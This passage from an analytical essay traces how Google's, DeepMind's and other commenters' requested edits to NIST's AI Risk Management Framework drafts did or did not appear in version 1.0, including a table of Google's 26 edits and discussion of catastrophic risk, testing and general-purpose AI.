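The organisation making the choice may not be the one harmed by it. If a bank chooses a more accurate model that it cannot explain, it makes fewer bad loans, but a rejected applicant loses the chance to find and challenge a mistake.

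NIST had already mentioned trade-offs in the first draft, so Google was asking for more emphasis and detail. In the second draft, NIST wrote that "tradeoffs are always involved" and that measurement could give managers a traceable basis for their decisions. In version 1.0, NIST added examples, including the conflict between predictive accuracy and interpretability that Google had described. NIST still left the decision to organisations, but said they should resolve trade-offs in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable", a condition Google had not proposed.

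### Catastrophic risk

None of Google's three submissions discusses catastrophic risk. In the April 2022 letter, Google said only that many AI risks were not well understood and could not be easily measured. Other organisations pressed NIST on catastrophic risk throughout the drafting.

In his 2021 submission, Brown wrote that evaluating long-term, low-probability, systemic and high-impact effects was one of the greatest challenges in managing AI risk. He wanted NIST to consider how small risks add up when companies deploy systems on a massive scale. If a recommendation system radicalised even 0.1 per cent of its users, he wrote, the consequences could affect the whole of society. On a platform with a billion users, 0.1 per cent is a million people. He also wanted NIST to address alignment, the problem of ensuring that advanced systems pursue the goals people intend.

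NIST copied much of Brown's wording into its December 2021 *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. Brown had written of "catastrophic or even existential risks to society", which NIST changed to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society". The rest of the passage, including the reference to alignment, is nearly identical. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the similarities between Google's letter and the second draft, where NIST mostly used its own words and other commenters had made some of the same requests.

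The passage was missing from the first draft, although NIST did mention large-scale harm to the financial system or global supply chain. Schuett and Anderljung said the most important omission was any discussion of catastrophic risk, and asked NIST to restore the passage. UC Berkeley made the same request. Both pointed out that an older NIST guide to risk assessment already included catastrophic effects. The Berkeley researchers were particularly concerned about large models used in many fields, because one weakness could cause failures in all of them. Their examples of recent advances included two Google models, BERT and PaLM.

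Google's submissions show no sign that it asked NIST to drop the passage, and the draft it was reviewing by April 2022 no longer contained such a passage. In 2021, though, Google had asked NIST to focus on risks that organisations could effectively estimate, while DeepMind had raised longer-term risks.

Instead of restoring the passage in the second draft, NIST wrote that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can sufficiently mitigate the risks. It did not adopt Schuett and Anderljung's proposals for a new characteristic covering misuse and a guiding principle on alignment with human values and intentions. Section 1.2.3 of version 1.0 kept the advice to stop, but gave catastrophic risks as one example of "unacceptable negative risk levels" and changed "mitigated" to "managed".

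The final text advises organisations to stop, not just to consider the danger, so in that respect it is stronger than the concept paper. But it no longer mentions the alignment of advanced systems or the combined effect of many small risks. NIST also did not say how likely a disaster has to be before the risk is "present".

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that would kill a million people. NIST defines risk as a composite of probability and magnitude. Multiplying the two, which is the simplest way to combine them, gives an expected loss of 100 lives. Version 1.0 leaves the developer to judge this risk, so one developer might call it catastrophic and stop work, while another might call it remote and carry on.

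## The second draft: Google's 26 edits and what version 1.0 did with them

By the autumn of 2022 NIST had settled the framework's structure, and Google's last submission was mostly about wording. Google labelled 21 of its 26 comments technical, three editorial and two general, but the labels are a poor guide to importance. The draft said that nobody fully understands how an AI system's data interact, and one "editorial" comment would have changed this to say that the system's developers may not fully understand it.

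Google marked its deletions with strikethrough, which is lost in plain-text copies of the file. In those copies, the old and new wording in row 16 look identical, but Google's stated reason makes clear that it wanted to remove the limit to third-party systems.

The table below compares each request with the second draft, which NIST published in August 2022, and with NIST's final *AI RMF 1.0*. A request counts as matched if the final text includes its substance, even if the wording or numbering differs. It counts as partly matched if NIST met some of it or addressed the objection differently.

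| Row | Google's request | Second draft | Version 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say developers "may not" fully know how data interactions drive a system | "is not fully known" | Sentence gone | Partly |
| 2 | Delete "human-defined" before "objectives" | "human-defined objectives" | "objectives" | Matched |
| 3 | Explain inductive bias | AI "not inherently bad or risky" | Passage gone, no explanation | Not matched |
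| 4 | Revisit the TEVV framing | TEVV throughout the life cycle | Same | Not matched |
| 5 | Add product development to the deployment stage | Absent | Absent | Not matched |
| 6 | Add psychological and economic harm to individuals | Too focused on physical harm, in Google's reading | Includes psychological safety and economic opportunity | Matched |
| 7 | Make "valid and reliable" the overarching quality, not "accountable and transparent" | The reverse, in Google's reading | "Valid and reliable" is the base, but the other still relates to all | Partly |
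| 8 | Limit "joint responsibility" to "certain points" | "joint responsibility of all AI actors" | Same | Not matched |
| 9 | Say opacity "may" worsen oversight problems, and not in all systems | Challenges "are exacerbated" | Biases "may be exacerbated" | Partly |
| 10 | Retitle "Valid and Reliable" as "Reliability" | Little on validity | Same title, new definition of validation | Partly |
| 11 | Write "poorly generalized" and refer to data not used in training | "non-generalizable to data beyond their training data" | "poorly generalized to data and settings beyond their training" | Partly |
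| 12 | Change "Fair" to "Fairness" in a title | "Fair – and Bias Is Managed" | "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed" | Partly |
| 13 | Adopt ISO's definitions of explainable and interpretable | NIST's own definitions | Same distinction | Not matched |
| 14 | Add that privacy involves trade-offs, with an example | Privacy risks "may overlap" with others | Trade-offs added, with a different example | Matched |
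| 15 | List supporting standards in an annex | No such list | Four NIST frameworks in Appendix B | Partly |
| 16 | GOVERN 6.2: plan for failures beyond third-party systems | Third-party data or systems | Same, but MANAGE 2.3 and 4.3 are broader | Partly |
| 17 | MAP 3.3: delete "narrowed" | "specified, narrowed, and documented" | "specified and documented" | Matched |
| 18 | Remove "third-party" from the outcomes | Third-party controls in Govern, Map and Manage | Map 4 covers all components; Govern 6 and Manage 3 keep the term | Partly |
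| 19 | Add an outcome on transparency and accountability | None in Measure 2 | MEASURE 2.8 | Matched |
| 20 | Add a check on whether the measures work | None in Measure 2 | MEASURE 2.13 | Matched |
| 21 | Specify energy consumption, source and efficiency | "Environmental impact and sustainability" | Same, without energy | Not matched |
| 22 | MEASURE 4.2: cover the whole life cycle | "deployment context(s)" | Adds "across the AI lifecycle" | Matched |
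| 23 | Define product design in Appendix A | No definition | No definition, but adds product managers and interface design | Partly |
| 24 | Specify "unwanted/harmful" bias | "the problem of bias" | "the problem of harmful bias" | Matched |
| 25 | Delete the sentence on the belief that AI works well everywhere | "One major false perception" | Humans "may assume" it | Partly |
| 26 | Add a section on use across all settings | None | A paragraph on cross-sectoral profiles | Partly |

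Eight requests match the final text, twelve partly match it and six do not. The partial matches are the least certain. In row 10, for instance, Google thought the section said less about validity than its title implied, and NIST fixed the mismatch by adding to the section. A stricter reader could count that as a refusal.

### Small changes of wording

The second draft defined an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Google asked NIST to delete "human-defined" because a system can also learn objectives, and gave reinforcement learning as its example. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, a person writes the rule that rewards the system, and the system learns how to earn the reward. But engineers can have a system infer the goal itself from people's ratings or behaviour, and "human-defined" describes that kind of goal poorly.

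NIST made the deletion, which slightly widened the framework. With the old wording, a company could have argued that a system with learned objectives fell outside the definition. The change also moved NIST's definition away from the OECD and ISO definitions it was adapting, both of which then said "human-defined". Google usually wanted NIST to follow international standards, and in row 13 it recommended the ISO document whose definition this edit departed from.

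In MAP 3.3, the second draft told organisations to specify, narrow and document what a system is for. Google replied that systems often take on new uses after deployment, that "narrowed" was subjective, and that narrowing was not necessarily an effective way to reduce risk. NIST removed the word and added that the scope should reflect the system's capability.

Narrowing a system's scope often reduces risk, though Google was right that it does not always help, since a badly designed system can do harm in a single narrow use. A pharmacy that limits its chatbot to opening hours and stock avoids the risk of wrong advice about doses. If the pharmacy later lets the chatbot answer medical questions, version 1.0 calls for documenting the new scope but no longer for considering a narrower one at that step. Google itself recommended limits in row 16 of the table, where it suggested programming "hard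 constraints" into systems to prevent behaviour outside a safe range.

Two of Google's comments concerned the word "bias". In machine learning, inductive bias is the set of assumptions a system uses to handle cases it has not seen. A program that predicts house prices by fitting a straight line assumes that each extra square metre adds the same amount. Without an assumption of this kind, it could not predict the price of a new house, so in this sense every learning system is biased. Google wanted NIST to explain this in the introduction. NIST did not, but it added "harmful" to the passage Google had marked in row 24 and to the name of the fairness characteristic. The second draft had already said that bias "is not always a negative phenomenon".

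In row 11, Google argued that few models extrapolate well and that only a failure to interpolate should count as a lack of robustness. For a system trained on X-rays of patients aged 20 to 80, reading a new X-ray of a 50-year-old is interpolation, because the training data included similar cases, while reading a child's X-ray is extrapolation.

NIST used Google's phrase "poorly generalized" but did not accept the company's argument. It kept the word "beyond", added "settings", and still defined robustness to include unanticipated uses. This was the safer choice for patients, because if a hospital uses the system on children, a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whatever engineers call it.

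Google's least successful request was to delete a sentence near the end of the draft. NIST had written that "one major false perception" was the presumption that AI systems "work – and work well – in all settings". Google objected that not everyone has that perception, but NIST had claimed only that it was a major one. In version 1.0, NIST softened the sentence to say that humans "may assume" this, but moved it from the last page of an appendix to the opening discussion of risk, where more people will read it.

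### Requests for stronger guidance

Other edits would have given organisations more to do. The second draft had an outcome under Measure for almost every trustworthiness characteristic, but none for transparency and accountability. Google proposed one, and version 1.0 covers the subject in MEASURE 2.8. Google's version was more demanding. It would have had organisations evaluate a system regularly and maintain the measures, whereas NIST asks them to examine and document the risks.

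Google also wanted organisations to check whether their trustworthiness measures were effective. A bank might test its lending system every month with a fairness metric while rejected applicants keep complaining about a problem the metric does not detect. MEASURE 2.13 covers this, as organisations following it evaluate the effectiveness of their metrics and processes.

In rows 16 and 18, Google argued that controls for third-party technology were good practice for all AI. The argument is sound, and not obviously self-serving, since Google builds many of its own systems. A hospital that has a backup plan for a scheduling system it bought needs one just as much for a system its own staff wrote. NIST broadened two outcomes under Map to cover every component of a system. It left the contingency plans in GOVERN 6.2 under third-party risk, but added outcomes under Manage on recovering from unknown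 risks and from incidents generally.

NIST did less with row 21, where Google proposed that organisations record how much energy they use for training, where it comes from and how efficiently they use it. These details matter because companies that use the same amount of electricity can cause very different emissions. Version 1.0's discussion of risk mentions the energy implications of heavy computing, but the outcome still refers only to environmental impact and sustainability.

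In version 1.0, NIST's figure includes psychological safety and economic opportunity under harm to individuals, as Google had asked. But NIST removed "physical or psychological harm" from the definition of a safe system. The new definition still covers danger to "human life, health, property, or the environment", so it covers psychological harm only as a form of harm to health.

Six of the edits (rows 1, 9, 11, 17, 24 and 25) qualified or removed a warning or a limit, and NIST met all six at least in part. Another seven (rows 16, 18 to 22 and 26) extended the guidance. NIST met three of these in full, met three in part and left one out. Google was therefore trying to add to the guidance as well as soften it, and the softening edits fared slightly better.

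Row 8 is harder to classify. NIST had called it "the joint responsibility of all AI actors" to decide whether AI was suitable for a purpose. Google said this left each party unsure of its duties, a complaint it had also made about the first draft. DeepMind worried about NIST's wording too. Google proposed inserting "at certain points" but didn't say which points, so the edit would not have helped much. NIST left the sentence unchanged but wrote elsewhere that different actors "have different responsibilities and awareness depending on their roles".

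### The dispute over testing

In its bluntest comment, Google called the TEVV framing "fundamentally incorrect". Google thought the framing should have included the objective function, the numerical score that a system learns to improve, alongside the problem statement and the data.

Suppose a health insurer wants to find the patients who most need extra care. It has no direct record of need, so its engineers train a system to predict future spending. The system could pass every test of its spending predictions and still overlook sick people who cannot afford to see a doctor. The mistake was choosing to predict spending, and tests that assume this choice was right will not reveal it.

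DeepMind welcomed the emphasis on TEVV but shared the concern about design, because early choices about the problem and the desired outcome "will matter greatly". It asked only for more balanced language.

Danks and Meier-Hellstern found the focus on testing unsurprising, given NIST's mission, but thought it left out key parts of development. NIST's diagram paired the "plan and design" stage with the TEVV activity "audit and impact assessment", which they regarded as work for after deployment. They also wanted developers to analyse their training data for bias and record the results in a "data card", a short document describing a dataset's origin and contents. A "model card" would describe the finished model, including its intended uses and test results.

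The three responses are not fully independent, because Meier-Hellstern worked at Google and DeepMind had the same parent company. Their shared point about design is still reasonable, and the insurer's mistake shows why it matters.

But "fundamentally incorrect" is too strong. The second draft already placed the first TEVV tasks at the design stage, including validating the assumptions behind a system's design and data collection. A careful team doing that work could have questioned the insurer's use of spending as a substitute for need. NIST also listed defining a system's objectives and gathering its data as tasks for AI designers, separate from TEVV.

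NIST kept TEVV throughout the life cycle in version 1.0, but replaced the statement that TEVV tasks are "foundational to risk management" with one that they "can provide insights" and help organisations anticipate impacts. It also added that, ideally, the people who verify and validate a system should be different from those who build it. An advantage of treating testing as a distinct activity is that someone outside the design team has a reason to ask why the system predicts spending at all.

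### General-purpose AI and later revisions

In its last row, Google asked for a new section on using a system across all settings. It wanted developers of general-purpose AI to produce "robust guidance and documentation" on the settings in which they had tested and validated a product, and on those where nobody should use it. In the previous row, Google had asked to delete the warning that AI does not work well everywhere. The two requests seem inconsistent unless Google preferred specific instructions from developers to a general caution. Specific instructions would be more useful to a deployer.

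The request also gave developers a definite duty, which Google's earlier comments on responsibility had not done. For example, a developer following it would tell an employer that it had tested a language model on summarising documents but not on ranking job applicants, though the employer could still use it to rank applicants anyway.

DeepMind proposed a profile for general-purpose systems, meaning a version of the framework adapted to one kind of use. But because so many companies take part in building and using such a system, DeepMind was unsure from whose perspective NIST should write the profile, or whether any profile could divide responsibility among them.

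NIST did not add Google's section. Instead, version 1.0 introduced "cross-sectoral" profiles, which cover models or activities common to many industries, and gave large language models as an example. Comments may not have been the only reason, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second draft and the final text, and NIST also added generative AI to its list of risks that existing guidance did not handle.

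NIST's Generative AI Profile followed eighteen months later, in July 2024, according to Schlenoff's *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit*. NIST says the profile proposes actions for managing the risks of generative AI, from which organisations can choose according to their goals and priorities. This is closer to DeepMind's request than to Google's, but the subject is not quite the same as either company's, since a program that only produces pictures of furniture is generative but not general-purpose.

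NIST has not yet replaced version 1.0, as far as its public pages show. The White House's order to revise it covers references to misinformation and climate change, as well as diversity, equity and inclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of NIST slides from March, listed the order among its tasks, and in August 2026 NIST still described the revision as "in progress". The agency had originally planned a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028.

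The order affects some passages more clearly than others. GOVERN 3 is explicitly about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. The outcome to which Google wanted to add details of energy use mentions "environmental impact" but not climate change. NIST could therefore leave it unchanged or decide that the order was meant to cover it.

### How far the matches show influence

NIST has described only in general terms how it used the comments. In version 1.0, it wrote that responses, workshops, public forums and "many small group meetings" had informed the framework. No known NIST document explains its decision on each comment, so a match between Google's edits and version 1.0 does not alone prove influence.

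Other commenters raised several of the same points as Google. Avanade called the sentence in row 1 convoluted, and Danks and Meier-Hellstern called it misleading because it implied that people could measure a system's risks only by understanding its inner workings. They pointed out that testers can also feed a system difficult inputs and examine the outputs. NIST deleted the sentence, which fits these objections better than it fits the milder rewrite Google proposed. Avanade also asked where interface design belonged in the appendix on AI actors, and NIST added it. Amazon Web Services sent NIST its own list of proposed changes with an explanation for each. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) arrived the day before the deadline.

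NIST could also have found some problems without Google's help. Anyone comparing the seven characteristics with the outcomes under Measure would have noticed that transparency and accountability were missing, so row 19 is weak evidence of influence even though it is a clear match.

Shared wording is better evidence, especially when the words are unusual. In row 14, Google proposed adding that privacy risks "come with trade-offs with these other equities". In NIST's final text, the risks "come with tradeoffs with these other characteristics". Two writers are unlikely to have produced such awkward phrasing separately, and NIST put it in the same sentence that Google had marked. NIST left out Google's example that limits on collecting demographic data can make it harder to test for fairness, and wrote instead that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, with effects on fairness.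 NIST likely also borrowed "poorly generalized" from row 11, though that phrase is shorter and more ordinary.

The evidence that NIST used DeepMind's comments is even stronger. DeepMind had asked NIST to distinguish systems that can defer a decision to a human expert from those that a human decision-maker uses as "an additional opinion". It added that some systems need little human oversight, "such as models used to improve video compression". NIST included both the distinction and the example in version 1.0, in almost the same words. Video compression is such an unexpected example in a document about risk that NIST very probably took it from DeepMind's letter. DeepMind had also suggested presenting trustworthiness as a spectrum, and NIST wrote that it "ranges across a spectrum".
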